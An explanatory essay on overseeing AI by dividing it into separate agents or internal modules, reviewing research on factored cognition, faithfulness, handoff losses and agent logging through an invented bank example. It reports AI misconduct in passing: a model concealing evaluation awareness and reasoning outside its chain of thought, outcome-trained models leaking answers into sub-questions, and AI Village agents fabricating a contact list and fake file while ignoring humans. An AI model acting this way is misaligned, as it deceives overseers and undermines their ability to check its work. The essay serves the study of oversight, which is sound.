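# Separate agents or modules inside one network: two routes to overseeing AI

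## Two ways to divide an AI system, and what an overseer needs from either

Oversight of an AI system means that people, or systems they trust, can observe what it does and why, and can correct or stop it. A single large network is hard to observe because nobody can follow by eye the arithmetic that turns a question into an answer. One response is to divide the system into parts and watch the boundaries, where one part passes information to another.

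Developers can split a task among separate model calls that communicate through messages, tools or files, which is called external decomposition. They can also look for, or train in, a division of labour among the parts of one network, so that researchers can study or remove one part with little effect on the others. This is called internal modularity. The two approaches grew out of different research traditions. Roughly, external decomposition gives an overseer text to read, while internal modularity gives them parts of the network they can turn off.

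### What happens inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a huge set of numbers that training adjusts little by little until the predictions are good. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model. No one writes them by hand. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), developers only need to design the training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the resulting mechanisms.

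Activations are the temporary numbers that the network computes from a particular input. If a bank runs two customers' files through the same model, the weights stay the same but the activations differ.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack many layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design, and later research on model internals has relied heavily on its description. Each token has its own running list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting numbers and everything the earlier layers have added. Attention heads take information from one token's stream and add it to another's, which is how a surname on page one can affect the treatment of "he" on page three. The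 attention layers alternate with layers of simple units called neurons, which work on each token separately.

A transformer is awkward to divide because all its layers communicate through the residual stream, and whatever one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless something actively deletes it. The stream also carries results from far more neurons than it has dimensions. One neuron layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the stream has received results from 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions. They expect activations at such a bottleneck to be unusually hard to interpret.

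The components on an architecture diagram don't correspond to separate functions either. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that individual neurons and attention heads respond to several kinds of thing. The modules that matter for oversight are parts of the network with their own functions, which researchers have to find or train in. They test whether a part is such a module by ablation, switching it off to see what the network can no longer do.

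On its own, a language model only produces text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, with its own context and tools. The context is all the text the model can attend to at a given step, including its instructions, the documents it has received and its own earlier output. In a tool call, the model writes a request in a fixed format, for instance to search a company register. Ordinary software then runs the search and adds the result to the context. Many models also write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning in text before an action or an answer. People can read it and later steps can draw on it, but the computation that produces each token still takes place in activations.

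### A bank checks a customer

Suppose a bank has to check a new customer, a furniture importer, before it opens an account. (The bank is invented.)

In one design, the bank uses three agents. A gathering agent searches the company register and the news, then writes a one-page summary. A screening agent compares the people in that summary with sanctions lists and returns any matches. A deciding agent receives the summary and the matches, and answers with approve, refuse, or refer to a human. Each message that passes findings along is a handoff, and the bank's software saves every handoff.

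The next day a compliance officer doubts the decision and opens the log. The gathering agent reported two directors. The screening agent flagged one because a person with the same name is on a sanctions list. The deciding agent approved the account because the director and the sanctioned person have different dates of birth. If the officer finds that the director's date of birth is wrong, she can trace the error to the gathering agent's summary, correct it, and rerun the later steps, which she couldn't do with a bare "approve". But the log doesn't show why the gathering agent left a third director out of its summary. Each agent is a complete language model, and is as opaque inside as it would be if it did the whole job. All three may run on the same weights.

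In the other design, a single network takes the whole file and returns a decision. Its developer has trained it so that one removable part of the weights holds detailed knowledge of how to launder money through shell companies. The bank wants that knowledge for checking customers, but it also uses the network to answer questions on its public website, and it doesn't want the network to explain the techniques to anyone who asks there. So the bank keeps that part in the copy that checks customers and removes it from the website's copy.

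When the network has a removable part, the officer can run the importer's file twice, once with the part on and once with it off. If the network refuses the account in only one run, the refusal depended on something in that part. Reading messages is a less direct test of what the network used. But the part and the rest of the network exchange long lists of numbers, so she can't read a message such as "third director, same address as eleven other companies".

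However, tools now exist that turn activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. Both are rewarded according to how accurately the activation is rebuilt. In the pre-release audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases where the model's activations indicated that it believed it was being evaluated, although it did not say so in its output. But the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the bank's officer would need some way to check the translation, whereas the handoff in her log is the exact text that the deciding agent received.

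The bank could combine the designs by running its three agents on a network with a removable part. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from Ought, a non-profit that worked on divided reasoning, presents task decomposition and research on model internals as complements, in that the better people are at decomposition, the less they have to rely on reading the network.

### Five questions to ask of any division

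Both designs look tidy on a diagram, and a diagram is poor evidence. These questions apply equally to messages between agents and to connections inside a network, and later sections answer them for each method:

1. What does the system record?
2. Is the record complete?
3. Does the recorded material drive the result?
4. Can the overseer intervene on one part?
5. What does the division cost in capability?

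The three agents cannot work without sending messages and making tool calls, so the bank only has to save these to have a record. In the single network, activations are lost as soon as they have been used unless someone arranges to store them, and the raw numbers are of little use without a tool to interpret them.

Completeness is harder to establish, since an overseer cannot easily look for what the log leaves out. Hidden state is information that affects a system's behaviour but does not appear in the record the overseer reads. The gathering agent might keep a notes file that nobody thought to log. It might also decide something in its activations without writing it down, which has become more likely as models have improved. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving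 problems without putting its reasoning into the chain of thought. In the single network, some knowledge of shell companies may sit in weights outside the removable part, in which case the part's boundary does not fully show where the knowledge is.

A complete record can also give a reason that had no effect on the decision. The deciding agent's message gives different dates of birth as the reason for approval, but the agent might have approved any customer whose summary sounded confident. The officer can test this by editing the message so that the dates match and running the step again. If the answer is still "approve", the approval did not depend on the stated reason. Ablation is the corresponding test inside a network.

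How developers train the parts also matters. Ought's example is MuZero, a game-playing system with separate networks for representing the position, predicting how it changes, and choosing moves. Training optimizes all the networks jointly for reward, so the network that predicts changes need not contain anything a person would recognise as the dynamics of the game, even though it looks like a world model. Likewise, if the bank trained its three agents together on a score for the final decision, their messages could drift towards whatever raised the score, and would no longer have to mean what they appear to mean.

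Intervention is the "correct or stop" half of oversight. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic includes the company's ability to "oversee and intervene in actions that AI agents take" on its own systems among the things to measure. The bank's officer can hold a handoff until a person has approved it, or take away the gathering agent's web access and leave the other two agents alone. With the single network, she can remove a capability outright by removing the part that holds it. This is stronger than telling the network not to use the capability, provided that the knowledge really was confined to that part. She should also check whether the network lost anything else. If it can no longer make sense of ordinary company accounts, the part held more than its label suggests.

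Dividing a system can also make it less capable or less efficient. The deciding agent works from a summary and never sees the documents, so it can't use anything the gathering agent left out, and three agents may need more computation than one. A network whose training forces knowledge into separate places may end up weaker than an unconstrained network of the same size. A safety argument has to account for this, because a bank that gets better decisions from an undivided system has a continuing reason to use that one. Ought expected this pressure to be strong. It thought end-to-end training could almost always improve a divided system on any single measure, but that the system would lose parts that people can interpret separately.

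### Where the two ideas came from

Networks of experts are the older idea, and they began as a way to make learning faster. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) addresses interference, which occurs when one network learns several subtasks and weight changes that help with one tend to spoil another. Its system has several small expert networks and a gating network that decides which expert should handle each case. Earlier versions blended the experts' outputs and scored the blend, with the error $\lVert d - \sum_i p_i o_i \rVert^2$, where $d$ is the desired output, $o_i$ is the output of expert $i$, and $p_i$ is the share the gating network gives it. This trains each expert to cancel the error left by the others, so a change in one changes what all the others have to learn. The paper proposes scoring each expert on the whole answer, with the error $\sum_i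 p_i \lVert d - o_i \rVert^2$, and uses a refinement of this in its simulations. The experts then compete, and the system tends to give each case to a single one. The paper tests the system on distinguishing four vowels spoken by 75 people. Mixtures of four or eight experts needed about 1,100 passes through the training data, compared with 2,200 to 2,400 for ordinary networks of similar size, and every system classified 90% of the test cases correctly. The division of the task emerged during training, with some experts concentrating on one pair of similar vowels and some on the other. In every run, all but two or three experts ended up practically unused.

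Dividing up reasoning was meant to help with oversight from the start. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) asked how to train a model on tasks too large for any person to judge. In its method, iterated amplification, a person breaks a question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the improved model serves as the helper in the next round. The division exists only to generate training data. The finished model may solve the problem in an entirely different way, and Christiano and colleagues wanted that freedom because solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole. Ought, where Christiano sat on the board, used the same recursive scheme but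 emphasized keeping the reasoning explicit. Ought's *Factored Cognition* (2018), the transcript of a talk, describes a tree of questions in which a different person works on each one for perhaps 15 minutes, seeing only the question and the answers to any subquestions they ask. The workspaces record what was available at each step, and the isolation and short time limit are meant to guarantee that no "unobserved latent state" builds up. It was an open question whether people could do difficult thinking under those conditions. In a progress update that July, Ought (2018) reported two software prototypes and some informal trials with single users, and was planning a test with about five participants to find out how much harder decomposition becomes when the workers are truly isolated.

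## Dividing a question into sub-questions answered separately

Factored cognition, as Ought defines it, means breaking a sophisticated piece of reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. In the simplest version, a model splits a question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call, and combines the answers in a final call. Each sub-question gets a fresh context, which doesn't include the reason for asking it.

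*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. It splits this into three sub-questions, answered in order: which countries were the founding members, what the capital of each is, and which of those cities is northernmost. Software fills a blank in the second sub-question with the list of countries before sending it to the model.

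An overseer who doubts the answer can look for the step that determined it. The answer is Germany if the model counted the six countries that formed the European Communities in the 1950s, and Denmark if it counted the twelve that belonged when the Union began in 1993.

### Trees of questions, HCH and iterated amplification

If a sub-question is still too hard to answer in one go, whoever receives it can split it again, and the work becomes a tree that grows quickly. If every question splits into five and there are six levels below the original question, the tree contains $1 + 5 + 5^2 + \dots + 5^6 = 19{,}531$ questions. At 15 minutes each, as in Ought's original scheme, they would take about 4,900 hours.

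Paul Christiano's HCH is the idealized, endless version of such a tree. The name is a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". Let $H(q; A)$ be the answer a person gives to question $q$ when they can put sub-questions to an assistant $A$, and let $H(q)$ be the answer they give alone. Then trees of increasing depth are

$$\mathrm{HCH}_0(q) = H(q), \qquad \mathrm{HCH}_{n+1}(q) = H(q;\, \mathrm{HCH}_n)$$

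and HCH itself has no limit on depth. Nobody could run it with real people. It describes what a trained model might aim to compute.

Iterated amplification, the training method of Christiano and colleagues, aims to approximate HCH without building the tree. Suppose $A_0$ imitates a person working alone, and each later model $A_{n+1}$ learns the answers the person gives with help from $A_n$. If training copied the answers perfectly, $A_n$ would answer exactly as $\mathrm{HCH}_n$ does, because each round adds one level to the tree. Each training example still takes only a few minutes of one person's time and a few calls to the current model. Short tasks also make the data easier to collect, since a developer can record thousands of people working for ten minutes but not for ten years.

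The scheme needs training to preserve the person's good intentions as well as their competence, and a mistake in $A_1$ can affect every answer that trains $A_2$. Workers who each see a small piece of a hard question must also be able to solve it together. If they can't, developers will prefer systems trained some other way. The overseer of the finished model has no tree of sub-questions to read unless the model writes out a new one.

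### What happened when people tried it

Ought tested whether this kind of splitting works by having people solve programming problems in relay from September to November 2018. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed the code and notes to someone who had seen none of it. Goldhaber and Evans (2020) report in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that the players solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One player remembered opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and a few times spent the whole ten minutes reading. That player made the most progress when someone earlier had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The organizers couldn't tell whether the trouble came from the problems, the teams or the software.

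By 2019 Ought had also found that completing any interesting task this way required extremely large trees of sub-questions. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains its switch to dividing up the evaluation of answers instead. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, and experts or ordinary trained models can supply the answers. In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, and one was honest while the other tried to trick the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and for each one a different judge chose between the experts' answers in the same way. The experts could argue as they liked but could not misquote the text.

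These trees also grew, and one was still unfinished after more than two months, when 22 people had worked on 195 assignments. Ought had expected good questioning strategies to emerge as people played, but they didn't, and it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. Its trials with language models were also at an early stage. A system based on the 2019 model GPT-2 split web questions into parts, searched Google for each part, and answered about 30% of the questions correctly.

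Ought (2020) then ran a simpler test. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert backed the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge saw one step of this argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step of its argument passed. Judges who saw just the claim did no better than chance, but when judges checked the fullest version of the arguments step by step, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones.

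That result is promising but has a large weakness. Ought chose the scoring rule after seeing the data, and judges disagreed so much that the choice of rule greatly affected the result. Under a more ordinary rule, the share of accepted claims that were true fell from 91% to 60%. Ought closely examined nine accepted claims that were false, and in eight of them the judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing.

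One of the nine shows a problem that better judges might not fix, because a judge who sees only a quotation can reason perfectly well and still be wrong. The false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which suggests teenagers. Other details in the review pointed to older people (one was a college graduate), but no short quotation brought those details together. Ought writes the general pattern as $P(S \mid q) > 0.6$ and $P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1$, where $S$ is the false claim, $q$ the quotation and $t$ the whole text.

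### Does the written reasoning match the real reasoning?

A language model may also write reasoning steps that differ from the ones it uses. Its reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether splitting questions makes the reasoning more faithful.

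They compared three ways of prompting a model built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. With ordinary chain of thought, the model reasoned step by step. With decomposition in one context, it wrote sub-questions and answered them in one continuous text. With decomposition in separate contexts, it wrote a list of sub-questions, and isolated calls answered those that had no blanks left to fill from earlier answers. The model then used the new answers to fill in blanks in the remaining sub-questions, revised the list and repeated the process until it signalled that it had enough information. A final call received the original question and all the sub-questions and answers. They tested the three methods on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets.

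Nobody can observe the model's true reasoning directly, so the tests were indirect. In one, the researchers cut the reasoning short and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. In another, they had the model insert a mistake into one step and continue from there. If the answer stayed the same, it probably didn't depend on that step. In a third test, they added a remark in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and in a fourth, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always "A". The model never mentioned these last two influences in the reasoning that the researchers checked, so a fall in accuracy meant that the written reasoning had left out something that affected the answer.

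| | Chain of thought | Decomposition, one context | Decomposition, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher means more reliance on it) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
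| Change in accuracy when every example has answer "A" | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

The model scored 79.7% with the same worked examples but no written reasoning. So using separate contexts lost about two-thirds of the accuracy that chain of thought had added.

The question-and-answer format seems to account for most of the gain in the inserted-mistake test, since decomposition in one context already raises the figure from 9.6% to 28.7%. But the model was more easily swayed by the user's suggestion when it decomposed the question in one context than when it used ordinary chain of thought, and only separate contexts helped. The methods differed little on the "always A" test, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute the small gain there to noise.

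It makes sense that separate contexts would help with a biased prompt. Suppose a user asks whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, and adds that they think the answer is no. A call that receives only "When was the band The Shins formed?" isn't exposed to that opinion. It returns 1996, another call returns 2004 for Paramore, and the final call would have to contradict those dates to agree with the user. The protection is incomplete because the call that chooses the sub-questions and the call that combines the answers both receive the user's remark, which may explain the remaining 9.2-point fall.

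The model sometimes wrote a sub-question that made no sense without the original question, got no useful answer, and then wrote nearly the same one again. Sometimes the answers supported several options, and the model picked one without explaining why.

A fault like this could be mistaken for better faithfulness. In a separate test, users described their beliefs before asking about philosophy, politics or language research. The model disagreed with the user 14.7% of the time with separate contexts and 4.7% of the time with chain of thought. An unbiased model would have disagreed about half the time. Radhakrishnan and colleagues don't attribute the higher rate to better faithfulness, because they think the model probably failed to phrase its sub-questions in a way that let it work out what the user believed.

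The inserted-mistake test has a similar ambiguity. A model that changes its answer when the mistake is inserted is using the written steps, which is good for an overseer who wants to read them, but it has also failed to catch the mistake.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the three-way comparison on a model from 2025 or 2026. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It rebuilds the separate-context method for two Qwen3.5 models and one Gemma 4 model and tests it on 100 questions designed to bring out social biases, but it does not include decomposition in one context.

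Their main measure compares how much each piece of information in a question affects the answer with how often the explanation credits it. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match. Separate contexts raised the correlation from 0.78 to 0.83 on the smaller Qwen model, from 0.73 to 0.78 on the larger one, and from 0.62 to 0.72 on Gemma. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. Luo and colleagues also measured how well an explanation helps another model predict answers to altered questions. That score rose slightly on both Qwen models and fell on Gemma.

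On the larger Qwen model, separate contexts did not reduce the number of strong influences that the explanation left out, even though isolation is supposed to block these hidden influences. Luo and colleagues point out that the model still sees the full question when it chooses the sub-questions. Their own method deletes whatever the first explanation didn't credit, then queries the model again in a new context. It cut the number of hidden influences from 12 to 6.

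There is more evidence about accuracy. Madhwal and colleagues used decompositions that they had checked by hand, so bad sub-questions can't explain their results. Answering the sub-questions in separate calls raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, on all six datasets, by up to 29 percentage points. It lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy on five of the six, by up to 7.8 points. Giving GPT-5.1 the same sub-questions in a single call made little difference. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models already carry out the necessary steps internally.

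Madhwal and colleagues also found that when a model's direct answer disagreed with its decomposed answer, the direct answer was often wrong. Abstaining in those cases caught errors better than standard measures of uncertainty did. An overseer could use this check even when decomposing the question does not improve accuracy. But the check detects wrong answers, and the study did not measure faithfulness.

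Asking for a breakdown within one context can lower accuracy. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested this on DeepSeek-V3.2 with 100 texts to classify as positive or negative. When the prompt asked the model to break down the indicators of sentiment one by one, a score for how much the answer depended on each step rose from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. Asking the model to explain why each step was necessary produced longer reasoning but hardly changed the dependence score.

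The loss of accuracy that Radhakrishnan and colleagues found in 2023 has reappeared with newer models, at least on fairly short questions. Tasks too long for a single context may be different. The gain in faithfulness looks smaller and less certain, but there have been too few experiments to conclude that it has disappeared.

### Supervising the steps or the result

These experiments with newer models changed only the prompts, not the weights. Developers who train a divided system must also decide what to reward. Ought distinguishes process-based systems, where people supervise the reasoning steps directly, from outcome-based systems, where training runs end to end and supervision applies only to the final result. In the European Union example, outcome supervision would reward the answer "Germany" however the model reached it. Process supervision would also check the list of founding members,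 which takes more work and may rule out shortcuts that score well.

*Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker, 2026) shows how far outcome supervision can distort a decomposition. One model received a question with some supporting passages and had to write abstract sub-questions for a much smaller model to answer. Training rewarded both models only when the final answer was correct, and accuracy rose from about 24% to 55%. But the share of sub-questions that contained the correct answer also rose, from 14% to 60%. The larger model was solving the problem itself and putting the answer in its sub-questions, so the smaller model only had to copy it out. Most of the change came in a single pass through the training data, during which the share tripled.

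In a second system, a model answered yes-or-no questions from a retrieved passage. Outcome training made it more accurate on ordinary questions, but it learned to rely on memory instead of the passage. Training lowered its accuracy from 86% to 54% when the researchers swapped in passages that implied the opposite answer, close to the 51% it would get by ignoring the passages.

Cao and colleagues then added a penalty for leaving the assigned role. For each possible next token $v$, they compare the model's predictions with and without its role instructions:

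$$u(v) = \log p(v \mid \text{role prompt}) - \log p(v \mid \text{neutral prompt})$$

The penalty grows as the pattern of $u$ across tokens moves away from its pattern before training. The model can still improve at the task, but its role instructions have to keep influencing it in roughly the same way. With the penalty, the share of sub-questions containing the answer stayed at 14%, and accuracy reached only 30%. On average, 86% of the apparent improvement had depended on breaking the division of labour.

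The smaller model was deliberately very weak, which made cheating more attractive. With a more capable partner, there might have been more room for honest improvement. The measurement also relied on knowing the right answers in advance. An overseer without those answers would see a series of readable questions and might not realize that one of them had given the answer away.

### Do overseeable parts make an overseeable whole?

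Factored cognition depends on the hope that people who can check every part of a system can thereby check the whole. Critics argue that this doesn't follow, because someone can understand every part and how the parts connect without understanding the whole. For example, an engineer can understand transistors, know how to wire them into a processor, and write the code that trains a neural network, yet have little idea what the trained network is doing.

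The critics make a similar argument about aims. Transistors are simple tools with no goals, yet if AI agents are possible at all, people can build them from transistors. Well-meaning agents may form a well-meaning organization if each can foresee what the organization will do, but workers who see only a small piece of a problem can't. Similarly, checking that every logic gate in a computer behaves properly wouldn't reveal that the computer was running a malicious program. The critics apply this argument to research on model internals as well. If ten thousand researchers each explained one small circuit of a network, someone would still have to work out what the circuits do together.

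Defenders of factored cognition agree that understandable parts don't guarantee an understandable whole, but they argue that people can choose to build one. They say people often do, with examples such as semiconductor factories, which have billions of components, and the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, which has tens of millions of lines of code. They see the remaining work as mostly large-scale engineering. They worry more that equally powerful systems that nobody understands might be much easier to build.

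The critics' argument shows only that composition can fail, but the experiments produced real failures. The judge who read about "rich kids" made a reasonable local judgement that the full review contradicted. Cao and colleagues trained a system whose sub-questions were each readable, but it no longer divided the work as its diagram suggested. These cases don't prove that every decomposition will fail, but they do mean that checking the steps one by one is not enough. An overseer should also test the whole system, for instance by changing a fact in the original question and seeing whether the change carries through the steps to the answer.

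Factories and operating systems are weaker evidence than they appear. Their designers specify what each part should do, then spend years testing the parts together. Software components also don't rewrite themselves to score better on the final test, whereas training the models on outcomes changed what their messages were for. Engineers can also understand a system well enough to repair it while missing serious flaws. That level of understanding may be acceptable when failures are recoverable, but it is a poor standard for an AI system that might deceive its overseers.

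The analogy works better for a system whose designers fix each part's role and enforce it during training. Cao and colleagues did this on a small scale with a penalty that kept the answers out of the sub-questions. But their unrestricted system was almost twice as accurate, and that gap creates the competitive pressure that the defenders worry about.

The method also depends heavily on how well language conveys meaning between the parts. People who are optimistic about trees of questions tend to think language does this well. Sceptics point out that clients often can't explain to a contractor what they want, even when both know what all the words mean. A sub-question can omit the reason for asking it, and its answer can omit a qualification that matters two steps later, much as facts get lost in handoffs between agents. Longer messages would preserve more of this information, but they would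 give each worker more to read and the overseer more to check.

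## What agent pipelines record and what they lose at handoffs

Factored cognition sends each sub-question to a single model call. Larger jobs need agents, which can also search, write files and take actions. Developers connect agents in two main ways.

In a fixed pipeline, the designer sets the order of the stages, and each agent works from the previous stage's handoff. The bank's gathering, screening and deciding agents form a pipeline. An orchestrator is an agent that decides during the job what needs doing, assigns the pieces to subagents and reads their reports. An orchestrator at the bank might learn that the furniture importer has three directors, send a subagent to check each one, then order another search because one report mentions a holding company.

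Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *When to Use Subagents* that whether the split improves the work depends on how tightly the steps depend on one another. Either arrangement, though, gives an overseer more to record. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, reports that few of the companies consulted were deliberately connecting agents by mid-2026. The exception was coding tools, whose main agent starts others to work in parallel. Some customer-facing systems also pass work between agents, but they typically hand over the whole original context, so less can get lost.

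### What an overseer can log and restrict

An overseer can save each assignment, each tool call with its arguments and result, and the final report. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, also save each agent's full context when it acted, its instructions and tools, and the code that connects the agents. Some logs omit the context and keep only what the agents wrote. If the bank kept only such a log, the officer would see that the screening agent reported a match and that the deciding agent then approved the account, but not whether the deciding agent received the report.

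The bank can also give each agent only the tools its job requires, a practice called tool scoping. The screening agent, for example, can search sanctions lists but can't open an account. Permissions should shrink with each delegation. Otherwise a subagent can get around its limits by asking a more privileged agent to act for it, a weakness known as the confused deputy. Language models are especially prone to this because they tend to treat whatever they receive as a legitimate instruction. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at every sensitive action and shutting down an orchestrator's subagents along with it, since they might otherwise keep running with nobody in charge.

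Some agents can do their jobs without seeing the real data. An agent that drafts a letter can use a placeholder for the customer's address, and ordinary software inserts the address after checking that the agent has permission to send it.

### Why the environment should write the log

An agent's account of its own work is model-generated text and can be wrong. A screening agent might report that it checked both directors after checking only one. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) therefore have the environment, the software that stores the customer records and runs the tools, write the log. Whenever an agent calls a tool, the software records the tool's name, the arguments, a digest of the result and which agent made the call. If the agent never checked the second director, the log has no entry for that check.

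Developers can add this kind of logging to existing systems. Chen and colleagues did so without changing the agents' code, by placing a software layer between the agents and the language model to copy every request and response. Each running copy of an agent also needs its own identity, because readers can't tell five subagents apart if the log names only the model they share.

Records made by agents can mislead, as an episode in the AI Village shows. The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. Reid and colleagues recount that in mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while helping to organize an event. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a name that made it look like an export. Four agents then spent four days searching for the contacts, although humans repeatedly told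 them the list did not exist. If the shared file system had recorded who created each file and from what source, the agents could have seen that this file had no source. A 2026 incident at OpenAI also involved falsified records.

A log that includes tool results lets an overseer compare what an agent found with what it passed on. Li and Wang did this for hundreds of runs.

### How many facts survive the handoff?

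Li and Wang's experiment uses the checks that banks make to identify customers and detect money laundering. They wrote five scenarios and generated 100 tasks from them by varying the people, countries, amounts and ownership shares. In each task, the bank's policy manual determines the right action once certain facts are known. A small change in these facts can reverse the right action, as when a holding company's stake drops from 26% to 24%.

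Each task ran under three architectures. In the first, a single agent handled the whole case. In the second, a pipeline split the case into intake, research and decision stages, and only the intake agent talked to the customer. In the third, an orchestrator delegated work to subagents with limited tools and saw only their written reports. The tools, manual and general instructions were the same in all three. Agents saw a tool's result only if they had made the call themselves, and they were warned in their instructions that the next agent would receive only their summary.

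The 596 runs used Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. In another 30 runs, Li and Wang compared agents that had the manual in their context with agents that had to search it, and found no consistent difference.

They then counted how often a fact that one agent had discovered went missing before it reached the agent that had to act on it. A fact survived only if it appeared in every handoff along the way. These are the losses in tasks where the divided systems had to carry the fact across two boundaries:

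| | Single agent | Pipeline | Orchestrator and subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 (0%) | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 (0%) | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The zeros for the single agent are true by definition, because it makes no handoffs in which it could lose anything. It may still have failed to act correctly on some of the facts it found.

Dividing the work among subagents helped Qwen uncover relevant facts, which it did in 27 of 100 runs, compared with 16 for the single agent. Li and Wang think the orchestrator's assignments prompted more targeted questions. But the facts reached the orchestrator in only five of those 27 runs and were lost in handoffs in the rest, so the divided system decided with less information than the single agent had.

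Two of the scenarios mirror each other. In one, the agents should identify a company's hidden owner, screen that person and escalate the case to a human. Qwen's subagents discovered the relevant fact in 10 of 25 runs, but in 8 of those 10 it never reached the orchestrator. The orchestrator then had no reason to screen the owner, and the case went ahead without the escalation that the policy required.

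In the mirror scenario, the customer has the same name as a politically exposed person, someone whose public position raises the risk of bribery. Their dates of birth and nationalities differ, and under the policy those two differences clear the customer. The subagents found the mismatch in 16 of 25 runs but lost it in 14 of those. The orchestrator then received an unresolved match, so it escalated a customer it should have approved.

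A bank therefore can't solve the problem by telling the deciding agent to be more cautious. Escalating every case would catch the hidden owners but would also flag every innocent customer whose name caused a false match. In both scenarios, the agent that broke the policy was acting on another agent's faulty report.

The numbers are weak evidence for any particular rate of loss. Qwen's 56% comes from 16 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 77%. GPT-4.1-mini lost one fact in each divided system, too few to distinguish 3% from 6%. All 26 facts behind the 85% figure come from variants of the two mirrored scenarios. The simulated customer follows a script and responds to particular phrases, so an agent could miss a fact by wording a question unusually.

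A more basic problem is that only 8 of the 596 runs fully succeeded, meaning the system completed the task, broke no critical rule and escalated correctly. Nearly half of the runs were cut off before they finished. Because these agents almost always failed, it is hard to know whether agents good enough for a bank to use would have similar losses. Li and Wang acknowledge that they tested no frontier model, and that better instructions for writing handoffs might reduce the losses.

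### Do stronger models write better handoffs?

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on 56 small text-based games whose rules the player has to discover. The rules of each game fit in a 300-character note, and the models score well when given a note containing them. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In the relay condition, eight agents played one round each, and each left a 300-character note for the next.

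Every model did worse in the relay. In the last four rounds, GPT-6 Astra averaged 4.12 points out of 5, compared with 4.57 for the agent with a full memory. Liu calculates that the notes did not pass on 19% of what GPT-6 Astra gained from experience. For the other models, the share lost ranged from 26% to 48%.

Liu then separated the possible causes. Let $M$ be the score with full memory and $R$ the score in the relay. Let $F$ be the score when each new agent reads the complete record of earlier rounds, and $C$ the score when each agent receives a 300-character note whose writer could read that record. The loss then splits into

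$$M - R = (M - F) + (F - C) + (C - R)$$

Here $M - F$ is the loss from changing agents, $F - C$ is the loss from compressing the record once, and $C - R$ is the extra loss from writing each note from the previous note. For GPT-6.1 Sol, on the ten games where it lost most, these were −0.05, 0.82 and 1.82 points. Changing agents caused no loss, and 70% of the total loss came from writing each note from the previous one.

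Better instructions barely helped. Liu asked writers to revise the old note, or to keep a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, but neither helped nearly as much as giving the writer the full record. Liu's explanation is that notes contain conclusions, and an agent that has played one round often hasn't reached any. It drops observations because it can't tell that they matter, so the next agent can't compare them with its own. GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing in games it could work out within two rounds.

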